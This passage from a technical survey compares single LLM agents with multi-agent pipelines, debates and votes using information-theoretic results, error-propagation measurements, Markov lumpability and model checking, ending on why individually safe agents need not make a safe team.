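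Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They used two sets of questions that require several linked facts: FRAMES, and the part of MuSiQue whose questions need four. Every system had the same cap on thinking tokens, meaning tokens spent on intermediate reasoning, not on prompts or final answers. The single agent could use the whole cap in one call. In the sequential pipeline, a planner listed the steps, workers with equal shares of the cap carried them out in turn, and an aggregator wrote the answer. The other teams divided the question into parallel subtasks, gave workers different roles, held a debate, or had a judge pick among independent answers (an ensemble). These are the average accuracies over the four models and both sets, in percent:

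| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

None of the systems can reason usefully under a cap of 100 tokens. From 500 tokens up, the single agent has the best average, but its lead over the best team falls from 3 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. But debate beat the single agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, scoring 44.4% to its 41.3%. Without a cap, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newest model in the study, scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a sequential pipeline.

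Single agents and debates with the same cap on thinking tokens did not use the same number. With a cap of 10,000, Qwen3 used about 1,460 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question alone and about 4,470 in a debate, yet it scored higher alone (27.1% versus 24.4%). The Gemini budgets are less certain because Google treats the setting as a guide, not a hard limit. At the same cap, Google's software reported 1,687 thinking tokens for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent, nearly five times the length of the reasoning it displayed.

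The single agent's lead agrees with the theorem's ranking, but I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C) can't explain it. In the sequential pipeline, the prompts for every worker and the aggregator repeat the original question. The published prompts include no source documents, so the question is the only outside evidence any of these systems has. An ideal reader in the aggregator's position could ignore the messages and answer as well as an ideal single agent, so the theorem allows a tie. The gap must come from how real models use what they read. One likely cause is that Tran and Kiela tell the aggregator not to solve the question itself.

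Their error analysis also shows that both systems sometimes failed to use text they already had. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pipeline alone was right on 72 and the single agent alone on 124. In 9 of the 72, the right answer appeared in the single agent's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened to the pipeline in 23 of the 124.

If the single agent can use only a degraded version of C, the theorem no longer ranks the two systems, because the message may carry more information than the degraded context does. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3 on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens by corrupting the model's reasoning before it wrote its answer. When they replaced 30% of the reasoning with random tokens, the single agent still scored higher than the sequential pipeline, 24.3% to 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the pipeline led, 22.5% to 20.0%. The pipeline also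 led when they masked 70% of the words, 23.1% to 22.0%. The single agent stayed ahead when they deleted 70% of the words or inserted irrelevant sentences.

The corruption affected only the reasoning. The question was not corrupted, and each worker in the pipeline wrote its message after the corruption, so the next worker received that message intact. This is good evidence that handoffs can protect a system from its own garbled reasoning, but much weaker evidence that they can protect it from long or misleading source documents.

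### What each handoff costs

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) extends the argument to any decision evaluated with a loss function. (These results are from the first version, dated March 2026; the October version is largely a different study.) The model covers any arrangement of agents without loops. Information about the task enters only through outside signals, and everything else that happens in the network is processing. Some signals are shared, such as the user's request, and others are private to one agent, such as the result of a tool call.

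They compare this network with a central decision maker who sees all the outside signals and takes the best action given them. For any bounded loss function, the network's expected loss is at least as high as the central decision maker's. The proof is again by imitation. Once the outside signals are fixed, the network's final action depends only on its internal randomness, which the central decision maker could reproduce.

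Ao and colleagues also calculate the cost of a message when the final agent has to report a probability for each possible answer. Under logarithmic scoring, its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. An ideal agent reports the true probabilities given what it has read, so its average penalty is the uncertainty that remains. Acting on M instead of C therefore costs

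H(Y | M) − H(Y | C) = I(Y; C | M)

which is the term left over in the proof of the data processing inequality. Along a straight pipeline these costs add up. In the machine-part example they total 0.281 bits, of which the faulty relay accounts for 0.205. The number of handoffs tells us little by itself. A long chain that preserves the probabilities loses nothing, while one bad summary can lose everything.

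Ao and colleagues' experiment shows how bad a summary can be. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini answered 200 four-way multiple-choice questions with 90.7% accuracy. When the questions went through a chain of agents in which only the first saw the question, accuracy was 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. But the setup makes heavy losses likely. In the three-agent chain, they prompted the first agent to analyze the question without answering it, and didn't ask it to copy out the question or the options. On a subset of 50 questions, three agents reached 75.2% accuracy when they passed on four probabilities, compared with 58.1% when they passed on prose.

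A tool call or a new source breaks the chain that the theorem assumes. In the online shop example, the database specialist's queries bring in sales figures that were not in the original request. The specialist's report no longer depends on the request alone, so it can carry more information than the request about why sales fell. Ao and colleagues prove that an extra signal never hurts an ideal decision maker, and that it helps with at least some decisions unless it is redundant. They also tested gpt-4.1-mini on questions about 200 fictional entities that could not have been in its training data. A lookup tool raised its accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%.

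This answers the claim that a team can never have more information than the agent that started the task. It doesn't show that the team is useful, since a single agent with the same tool would also get the figures. Ao and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison of architectures must give both systems the same outside signals. The theorem compares the team with a center that receives every signal, but nobody can build such a center if permissions prevent any one agent from accessing all the data.

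### Debate and the average belief

In a debate, agents exchange messages and can correct one another. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) nevertheless proves that, under certain conditions, a debate leaves an agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged.

In this model, an agent gives each possible answer a positive weight and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities. After each round, the agent reads its own answer and its neighbors' answers, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each time it was given.

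Suppose an agent's weights are 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It now reads five answers. If the agents that gave them also have an average belief of 0.6, three of the five answers will be right on average, and the expected new belief is

(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6

The belief can rise or fall in any one debate, but these changes average out to zero. A process with this property is a martingale. The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of its neighbors, which holds at the start if all the agents are alike.

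A vote does help. If five such agents answer independently and have two options, the majority is right 68% of the time before any debate. Choi and colleagues therefore attribute most of the benefit of debate systems to the vote at the end. They tested this with five agents on seven benchmarks:

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
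| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% |

The exceptions include a test of common-sense questions, on which Qwen scored 85.7% with debate and 83.0% with a plain vote. Voting had its largest lead in arithmetic, where it was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% for debate.

The theorem is about one agent's expected belief, so it doesn't by itself show whether a vote works better before or after a debate. Debate tends to make the agents' answers more alike, and voting adds little when agents have copied each other. The model also leaves out the arguments. Its agents count answers, whereas a real agent can find a mistake in a proof and reject the conclusion, however many others accept it. Choi and colleagues tested a simple rule that breaks the balance, under which agents keep any answer that matched the last majority. With Qwen and two rounds, this raised the average to 76.3%, still slightly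 below a plain vote.

Two replies from January 2026 keep the model but change how agents update. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents also share how confident they are. If confidence is correlated with being right, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. An answer alone omits how sure the sender was, just as the majority verdict omitted whether the three tests agreed. The paper also recommends more varied first answers, which raise the initial chance of success but don't change how debate affects it. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique that each agent makes after reading the others. If training has made the critiques favor right answers, the expected belief in the right answer again rises. Both proofs assume that the agents have some signal of which answers are right, so how well the results apply to real models depends on how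 good that signal is.

### Reasoning that never returns to the evidence

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, applies the data processing inequality to the link between a debate and its evidence. Let E be the evidence and Oₜ everything the agents write in round t. If the agents read the evidence only before round 0, and each later round depends only on the one before, then

I(E; Oₜ₊₁) ≤ I(E; Oₜ)

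Shin states four conditions: the agents share the same parameters, receive the evidence once, use only the previous round's output and combine their outputs symmetrically. The inequality also holds when the agents are different models, as Shin accepts. A vote imposes a tighter limit, because a choice among K options carries at most log₂ K bits about the evidence, however much evidence there was. For a yes-or-no verdict, the limit is one bit.

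Many real debates don't meet these conditions. In the debates that Choi and colleagues ran, every agent received the original question again in each round, so any evidence in the question stayed available. A single model that reasons step by step with its prompt in context also keeps access to the evidence. Shin treats such reasoning as meeting the conditions only if later steps are assumed to use just the earlier reasoning. He also proves that the information can't fall if agents keep their earlier output and add new text written with access to the evidence.

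Losing evidence in this way does not necessarily lower accuracy. On 300 scientific claims, one debate design kept 88% of the accuracy of a system without debate, while a score for how well the evidence supported the reasoning fell by 43%. The lower score matters if someone has to check the reasoning, but it does not measure how often the answers are wrong.

### What a limited reader can gain

The theorem for a single agent and the one for a central decision maker both assume a reader with unlimited computing power, and this is their biggest departure from practice. A model that can't multiply two five-digit numbers in one go may succeed if it receives the partial products. By the inequality, these add no information about the answer, because the two numbers in the prompt already determine it.

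*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that counts only the information a given class of predictors can extract. Ordinary mutual information is a special case. Computation can create this usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds for it. This also explains why a language model may learn a lot from a calculator's result, even though the input numbers already implied it and an ideal reader would learn nothing from it.

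A single agent can also write partial products into its own context, so having a limited reader doesn't by itself give a team an advantage. It is more useful to compare systems that do the same amount of computing. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, a paper for the student research workshop at the computational linguistics conference ACL. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and estimated each method's computing time from its arithmetic and memory transfers.

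A single call that reasoned step by step scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times that call's computing time, self-consistency scored 68.7% at best, debate 70.0% and a mixture of agents 71.4%. Self-consistency samples one model repeatedly and takes the most common answer. In a mixture of agents, several calls draft answers, further layers of calls read all the drafts and write new ones, and a final call merges them. Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten samples, so with more computing time it probably would not have caught up with the other two methods. Having the model revise its own answer did worse than the single call.

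The differences are small. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the mixture's 2.7-point lead over self-consistency is suggestive at best. Wunderlich and colleagues rely instead on the pattern across many configurations, in which the mixture of agents came out ahead fairly consistently and debate was more efficient than self-consistency when it had more agents than rounds. They tested only 2024 models that were not trained to reason at length. Their debate result is the opposite of the averages Choi and colleagues found with smaller models and easier questions, so whether debate or voting does better probably depends on the model and the task.

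All the calls in the mixture used the same model and the same questions, without tools, so no outside information entered. If the lead is real, it comes from computation that a vote doesn't do. But reading other agents' work can also lower accuracy. When Wunderlich and colleagues replaced the 70B model with the 8B version for every call except the last, accuracy fell to 52.9%, 11 points below what the 70B model scored alone. An ideal reader that also had the question would have ignored the weak drafts.

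## The view that a pipeline can be predicted from its parts

Supporters of prediction want to measure how each agent responds to the inputs it may receive, combine those responses according to how the agents are connected, and forecast the behavior of the whole pipeline. The measurements are needed because a designer can't work out from theorems about information how much worse a real model will do after reading a bad message.

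Predicting a pipeline from its parts would save testing. With five candidate models for each of three positions, there are 125 possible pipelines but only 15 pairings of a model with a position. The worked example with agents A, B and C used this method, but its calculation of the separate paths assumed that the labels "right" and "wrong" contain everything about a message that matters to the next agent.

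### Sorting messages into classes

Nobody can measure the exact kernels, because an agent will almost never read the same message twice. Instead, we have to group messages into classes and count an agent's responses by class. "Right" and "wrong" are the coarsest useful grouping.

Agents' logs suggest that a modest number of classes can cover much of what agents do. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) sorts messages and tool results into states with simple rules, such as matching patterns in the text. In one example, an agent that helps a telecom company's customers sent messages it had never sent before in almost every conversation collected, but on new tasks it almost never met a new state. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts a small state machine from logs, with an arrow wherever one kind of step directly followed another. Across twelve public datasets, its machines have between 7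 and 43 states and score at least 0.997 out of 1 on replaying runs that weren't used to build them. That score measures whether a machine allows the steps that agents take. Forecasting also requires the right probabilities on the arrows, and a machine could score just as well with the wrong ones.

The condition that makes a grouping safe is lumpability, which the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell introduced. Take any two messages x₁ and x₂ in the same class. The grouping is lumpable if the next agent, with kernel K, is equally likely to produce each class of output from either message:

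Σ_{y in class j} K(y | x₁) = Σ_{y in class j} K(y | x₂), for every output class j

*Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) gives the same condition for an ordinary Markov chain, which uses the same table at every step. If the condition holds for every agent in a pipeline, each agent has a small table of probabilities from class to class. Multiplying these tables gives exactly the same result as composing the full kernels and then grouping.

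*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) illustrates the condition with Kemeny and Snell's weather in the Land of Oz, where each day brings sun, rain or snow. After either rain or snow, the next day is sunny with probability 1/4. A forecaster who only needs to predict whether tomorrow will be sunny can therefore merge rain and snow into "bad weather" without making the forecast less accurate. Sun and rain can't be merged in the same way, because the probability of snow the next day is 1/2 after sun but 1/4 after rain.

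According to *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007), grouping a Markov chain's states usually produces a process that isn't Markov, and there are too many possible groupings to check one by one. Even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

### A class that mixes two kinds of error

Suppose an upstream agent makes two kinds of error. Sometimes it flags its wrong answer as doubtful, and the agent that reads the message then recovers with probability 0.6. At other times it states the wrong answer with confidence, and the reader recovers with probability only 0.05. If the two kinds are equally common, the reader's recovery rate over all wrong messages is

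0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325

If 90% of the errors are confident, the rate is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105

The reader is the same agent in both cases, but its recovery rate depends on the upstream model. An estimate made with one upstream model therefore fails with another, and relying on it can reverse a design decision. Suppose the reader is right 95% of the time when it receives a correct message, and a designer plans to replace an upstream model that has a 20% error rate with one that has a 15% error rate.

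| Upstream model | Wrong messages | Confident share of errors | Recovery rate | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 50% | 0.325 | 82.5% |
| New, as forecast | 15% | 50% (assumed) | 0.325 | 85.6% |
| New, in fact | 15% | 90% | 0.105 | 82.3% |

The forecast promises a gain of three points, but the better upstream model makes the pipeline very slightly worse.

Splitting "wrong" into "flagged" and "confident" solves the problem if the reader treats all flagged errors alike and all confident errors alike, but it requires more measurement. When the same m classes describe an agent's inputs and outputs, its table has m(m − 1) independent entries, which is 2 for two classes, 6 for three and 90 for ten. Rare classes also take many runs to sample. If flagged errors make up 2% of messages, a tester needs about 5,000 runs to see a hundred of them, unless the tester writes such messages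 on purpose.

A handoff can also move an error from one class to the other. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent's uncertainty may be lost when it passes on an answer, query or tool result. The next agent can try to re-estimate the uncertainty from what it received, but it can't fully recover the information the sender had. Attaching a confidence score helps, but a single score doesn't show which part of the work was unreliable.

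Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, found that the effect of a wrong message can depend greatly on which model wrote it. On a set of questions that need several linked facts, the reader had the relevant passages and also received another agent's answer. Removing wrong messages raised accuracy by 6.7 points when gpt-4o-mini had written them, but lowered it by 10.5 points when kimi-k2.6 had. Where Kimi's wrong messages helped, the correct answer usually appeared somewhere in the message's reasoning, and the reader could pick it out. The two figures are rough because they come from 70 and 87 questions, not all the same ones.

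The effect of Kimi's errors also depended on the reader. They lowered the reader's score by 22.8 points on questions it could answer alone and raised it by 19.1 points on the rest. A usable class would therefore have to describe both the message and how hard the question is for the reader.

A weaker condition, called weak lumpability, requires the grouped process to be Markov for at least some starting distributions. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) discusses this condition and bounds the error when a grouping is only approximately right. For a pipeline, weak lumpability means that the recovery rate of 0.325 is safe to use while the upstream mix of errors stays fixed.

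Tests on an agent's logs can detect some bad groupings of its steps into states. The software in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) clusters the steps of an agent's runs into a few states, counts the moves between them and fits a Markov chain that ends in success or failure. It then tests whether the predicted numbers of steps in successful runs match the observed ones, and whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves prediction. On 15 simulated sets of logs in which the previous state did matter, only the second test detected the problem, and it did so in all 15.

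The fitted chain was tested on simulated logs for seven agent frameworks, all generated by actual Markov chains. It predicted what share of new runs would succeed within a given number of steps, with an error of at most 5.3 percentage points. This shows that the software can recover a Markov chain where one exists, but not whether real agents behave like one. Even a grouping that passes both tests may not transfer to a different upstream model. If an upstream model always makes flagged and confident errors in the same ratio, its logs can look perfectly Markov, but the recovery rate estimated from them will be wrong for a model with a different ratio.

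### REPA

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether measurements on separate agents can forecast how a whole system responds to an error. Its method, Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), measures how much an inserted error changes each agent's input and output, rather than sorting messages into classes.

1. They run a workflow twice on the same question, once as it is and once with an error inserted, such as a changed date in a source document. Each call to an agent counts as a separate node, so a few rounds of feedback become a longer workflow without loops.
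2. Another language model, the observer, compares the two versions of every input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 on four scales: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the sources and irrelevance to the task.
3. Regression on these scores gives two matrices for each node. The input-assembly matrix A turns changes in the source and in incoming messages into a change in the node's whole input. The response matrix M turns the change in input into a change in output.
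4. To make a forecast for a new question, they measure only the inserted error at the point where it enters. They then work through the nodes in order, using the predicted outputs of earlier nodes as the inputs of later ones.

A made-up case with a single scale shows the arithmetic. An error changes a planner's input by 0.5, and the planner's response is 0.8, so its output changes by 0.40. Two workers read the plan. For each of them, the plan has a weight of 0.7 in the input, which therefore changes by 0.28. The first worker is careful, with a response of 0.5, and the second is less so, at 0.9. Their outputs change by 0.14 and 0.252. An editor gives each a weight of 0.5 and has a response of 0.8, so the predicted change in the final text is

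(0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.252) × 0.8 = 0.157

This is the sum of two products, one for each path from the planner to the editor. For any workflow without loops, Yu and colleagues write the map from inserted error to final output as

G = C × (I + W + W² + … + W^L) × M × B

B describes where the error enters, M holds all the response matrices, and W holds the effect of each node's output on the outputs of the nodes that read it. The k-th power of W covers the paths with k handoffs, and L is the number of handoffs on the longest path. C picks out the final answer.

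The same algebra shows how errors in the local estimates add up. If the planner's output changes by 0.50 rather than the estimated 0.40, the extra 0.10 passes through the workers and the editor and shifts the final result by only 0.039. An error of 0.10 in the editor's response would shift the final result by the full 0.10. Yu and colleagues prove this relation in general, but it doesn't guarantee that the local errors are small.

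The tests of REPA used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and covered three Qwen models and six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, rounds of feedback and a mesh. For comparison, a direct regression mapped the inserted error to the change in the final answer without using anything in between.

| Model | Rank correlation, REPA | Rank correlation, direct | Mean absolute error, REPA | Mean absolute error, direct |
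|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method put all the test conditions in the right order, from those that pass on an error most strongly to those that pass it on least. REPA ranks the conditions well, but its advantage in absolute error is much smaller, and an average miss of 0.22 to 0.24 is large on scales that run from 0 to 1. Results on ten subject areas also show that a good ranking can come with large errors. Questions on DNA had a rank correlation of 0.93 and an error of 0.02, while questions on photosynthesis had a correlation of 0.82 but an error of 0.39. A designer could use REPA to decide which part of a workflow to protect first, but its predictions of how strongly errors are passed on are too inaccurate to take literally.

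The comparison may also overstate REPA's advantage, because the direct regression uses one matrix for all the places where an error can enter, whereas REPA takes the place into account. Averaged over the workflows, a factual error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points when every agent that reads the shared input received it, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent did. A separate direct regression for each place would have been a stronger baseline, and might have narrowed the gap without any composition.

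REPA's scores measure how much content changes, not the probability of failure. The clean run may be wrong, so a large change in the final answer may replace one wrong answer with another, or even correct it. The observer that scored the forecasting data received information about which error Yu and colleagues had inserted, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. That could have made its scores more consistent than a blind observer's.

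The matrices also describe only the average response, not the full distribution. Suppose one agent removes half of every error, and another removes all of it half the time and none of it otherwise. Both have a response of 0.5. Two agents of the first kind in sequence always leave a quarter of the error, while two of the second kind leave all of it in one run out of four and none in the others. If the full error spoils the answer but a quarter of it doesn't, the first pair never fails and the second fails 25% of the time, yet REPA's forecast is the same for both. Yu and colleagues ran these tests at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness in a model's word choice, so the data couldn't have shown much of the distribution.

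Linear models are a poor fit for voting in particular. With three voters, one voter's error doesn't change the verdict if the other two agree, but errors by two voters reverse it. A linear model has to spread this jump evenly over the voters.

Yu and colleagues used a related method to find the source of a fault. A separate, simpler model gives each agent a single score for how much its work has deteriorated, subtracts the part explained by upstream agents, and identifies the agent with the largest remainder as the source. It found the source in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose own output had deteriorated most. The false positive rate fell from 23% to 5%. The fault was easy to recognise because the disabled agent produced a placeholder with no real content. The disabled agent was also always the first one, so a rule that always picked the first agent would have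 found the source every time.

In a repair test that varied the location of the fault, the same kind of calculation was used to choose which agent to repair. Restoring that agent's original prompt raised accuracy from about 0.17 to 0.31, close to the fault-free system's 0.32.

### Forecasting a pipeline that nobody has run

REPA estimates each agent's matrices inside the same workflow that it then forecasts, so each agent keeps the same neighbors even though the test questions are new. This leaves the most useful part of the view untested, because a designer choosing among 125 pipelines needs measurements that remain valid when the neighbors change. The flagged-error example shows how a change of neighbors could make them invalid.

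*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) comes closer to forecasting a system from parts measured separately, though the parts are components of one agent, such as planning or context management. It represents an agent's behavior as a point in a high-dimensional space and measures how far each component moves that point. For pairs of components, the sum of the two separate moves is about the right length and has a median cosine of 0.90 with the actual combined move, where 1 would mean the same direction. Even if the lengths matched exactly, a cosine of 0.90 would put the predicted endpoint off by about 45% of the length of the move. With three components the cosine falls to 0.82. For pairs in two other environments, it is 0.63 in ALFWorld and 0.81 in SWE-Bench.

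A cruder forecast uses only one part of the pipeline. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) examines systems in which one model compresses a long text and another answers from the summary. The information each summary token carries about the original text accounts for about 71% of the variation in a measure of the second model's performance (R² = 0.71). This is enough to discard a weak compressor before running the full system, but not to predict how a particular second model will respond to a particular kind of mistake.

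### Agents as probabilistic automata

We need the distribution over whole runs, not just an average response, to answer questions such as how likely an agent is to book a flight before the user has agreed. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as an automaton, an abstract machine that moves between states according to fixed rules. At each step, the agent receives a perception, such as a user's message or a tool's result, and takes an action. The sequence of perceptions and actions is called a trace. Together, the agent and its environment determine the probability of every trace.

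Real configurations of an agent are too varied to list, so an abstraction maps them to a finite set of states. In Koohestani and colleagues' example, the states of a booking agent include "get the date", "confirm" and "book". If every outcome has a known probability, the result is a Markov chain, and a model checker (software that calculates what such a machine can do) finds the probability of reaching an unsafe state by solving linear equations. Say that in the "confirm" state the agent gets the user's agreement with probability 0.90, asks again with probability 0.08 and books without agreement with probability 0.02. The probability p that it ever books too early satisfies

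p = 0.02 + 0.08 × p

which gives p = 0.022.

Often nobody knows how likely a tool is to fail. The model then becomes a Markov decision process, in which some choices have no assigned probability, and the checker calculates the best and worst cases. If the agent books too early 5% of the time when the calendar tool is down, and still asks again 8% of the time, then in the worst case the tool is always down, and p is 0.054.

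How much a checker can establish depends on what the agent can remember between steps.

| Memory between steps | Matching machine | What a checker can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed maximum amount | Finite Markov chain or decision process | The probability of reaching an unsafe state |
| A stack of unfinished tasks, nested to any depth | Probabilistic pushdown system | Many questions about reaching a state, but not in general whether two agents allow the same traces |
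| An unlimited store, readable and writable anywhere | Turing machine | No general method, unless a limit on steps or storage applies |

The first row covers a booking agent that fills a fixed set of slots. The second covers a manager that delegates a task, waits for the result and then resumes. The third covers an agent that can take unlimited notes and reread any of them. Koohestani and colleagues advise designers to use the weakest kind of memory that can do the job. They also warn that the classification holds only if nothing outside the declared memory affects the agent's decisions, and the text in a model's context counts as memory.

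An agent that remembers only its context window has finitely many states, but far too many for a checker to go through, so in practice the checker needs an abstraction that merges configurations into fewer states. The definition of abstraction in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* is too weak for questions about probability, because it allows two configurations to share a state if the same moves are *possible* from both. For example, a reader can recover or fail after either a flagged error or a confident one, so the two errors may share a state even though the probability of recovery is 0.6 after the flagged error and 0.05 after the confident one. In a Markov chain, that shared state can have only one recovery probability. The paper's theorem that the finite model reproduces the distribution of traces therefore needs lumpability as an extra condition.

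A decision process can instead treat the mix of confident and flagged errors as unknown. For the old upstream model, which is wrong 20% of the time, the probability that the final answer is right then lies between 0.77 (if all the errors are confident) and 0.88 (if all are flagged). This range is wide, but unlike the single figure of 82.5%, it holds for any upstream model with the same error rate.

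A designer can narrow such a range by splitting states. Verification researchers have long done this automatically. They start with a coarse model, look for a path to failure, and split a state whenever the path exists only because the model grouped distinct states together. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds the states from an agent's execution logs, so the designer does not have to define them by hand.

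The state of a team of agents is the combination of all their states. Four agents with 20 states each have 160,000 combinations, plus a record of whose turn it is. That is still finite, so the same methods can handle a team with bounded memory and no shared store, if only just. If the agents share an unlimited store, they can use it as the tape of a Turing machine, and then no algorithm can decide in every case whether the team will reach an unsafe state, even though a checker could analyse each agent alone.

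## The view that good parts do not guarantee a good whole

A checker can pass every agent in a team and still miss a fault in the team as a whole, even if the team is small enough to analyze completely. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) stated the general view that "alignment of parts does not entail alignment of the whole". They offered a taxonomy of risks but no experiments. Formal results and measurements followed in 2026.

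### What the parts settle

On this view, a pipeline can lack a property that all its agents have. It can be unsafe even if every agent is safe, or give inconsistent forecasts even if every agent's forecasts are consistent. The stronger claim that nobody can work out a pipeline's behavior from its agents is false. If we know every agent's kernel exactly, and which messages enter which contexts, we can multiply the kernels to get the joint distribution, as we did for agents A, B and C.

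Suppose an agent acts badly half the time on a rare kind of input that appears once in 100,000 test cases. Its chance of failing a randomly drawn test is one in 200,000, so a tester who runs 100,000 tests has a 61% chance of seeing no failure. If an upstream agent sends it this kind of input 2% of the time, the pipeline acts badly in 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of runs, 2,000 times the rate in testing. Neither agent has changed, and the upstream agent's messages may be good answers to its own task.

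As with the recovery rates for flagged and confident errors, the measured rate depends on the mix of inputs. Whoever writes the tests determines that mix in testing, but the upstream agent determines it in the pipeline.

A guarantee that covers every input an agent could receive would still hold inside a pipeline. If each of n agents produces a bad output with probability at most ε on any input, the probability that at least one of them does so is at most nε. Tests can't establish such a guarantee for an agent that reads free text, because there are too many possible texts. The guarantee would also cover only faults that are visible in a single agent's output.

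### Two safe agents and a forbidden capability

Some faults arise only when two agents are combined. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes a system by its capabilities, such as searching for flights or querying a database, and by rules that specify which capabilities together provide another. In a trip-booking example, calculating a price and checking a visa together make it possible to book a flight. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything the system can reach from that set by applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

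The smallest example has three capabilities and one rule: u₁ and u₂ together provide f, which is forbidden. One agent has u₁ and the other has u₂.

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

In an office, u₁ might be reading the salary records and u₂ posting to the public website. Each agent is safe alone, but together they can publish everyone's salary. This can't happen if every rule needs only one capability, because if the two agents could then reach f together, one of them could also reach it alone.

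Spera concedes that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. In practice, a company that certifies its agents one at a time has no guarantee about the team. It can get one by pooling the agents' capabilities and computing the closure. This takes time proportional to the size of the rule list, but writing a complete list is hard.

Deciding whether any capability emerges only through a joint rule is P-complete, which means that a fast algorithm exists but running it on many processors at once probably wouldn't speed it up much. Spera defines a set as minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one member makes it safe. Checking this takes one closure calculation for the whole set and one for each member left out, so a set of ten capabilities needs only eleven. Spera states that the problem is coNP-complete, which would make a fast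 algorithm very unlikely, but this can't be right unless P = NP. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take very long because there can be so many of them. If a forbidden action has 20 requirements and either of two capabilities can meet each one, there are more than a million such sets.

Spera found joint dependencies in 42.6% of 900 published records of agents using several tools. Rules with several preconditions are therefore common, although the records don't show how often such rules lead to anything forbidden.

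The framework is also all-or-nothing, whereas a kernel gives probabilities. Spera leaves the probabilistic version open. The smallest example is easy to work out. If the rule works with probability q, each agent alone reaches f with probability 0, and the pair reaches it with probability q. Larger systems are harder because several rules may depend on the same uncertain step.

### Coherent forecasts that don't fit together

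Probabilities can fail to combine even if nothing is forbidden. A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution could give all of them. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, asked four specialist agents about the largest US stock market listing by an AI startup in 2026. Each agent gave the probability that the company would be in a different category: infrastructure, model development, applications or something else. Exactly one of these has to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they added up to 2.50. Each specialist had given a legitimate answer to its own yes-or-no question without knowing about the other three.

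Kotawala measures the problem by the compositional residual. First, each specialist's own forecasts are replaced, if necessary, by the nearest coherent ones. Let p be the list that the system then assembles, and r any list that is coherent as a whole. The residual is the distance from p to the nearest r:

ε* = min over r of √(Σ_i (p_i − r_i)²)

When exactly one of m outcomes must happen, subtracting the same amount from every forecast usually gives the nearest coherent list, and then ε* = |Σ_i p_i − 1| / √m. In the example, ε* = 1.50 / 2 = 0.75, and each forecast falls by 0.375.

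Kotawala proves that when a system takes each forecast from a single specialist, coherence within each specialist's forecasts guarantees a coherent whole only if no constraint links questions that belong to different specialists. If every specialist gave coherent answers to every question and the system averaged them, the result would also be coherent, but with four specialists this would take four times as many calls.

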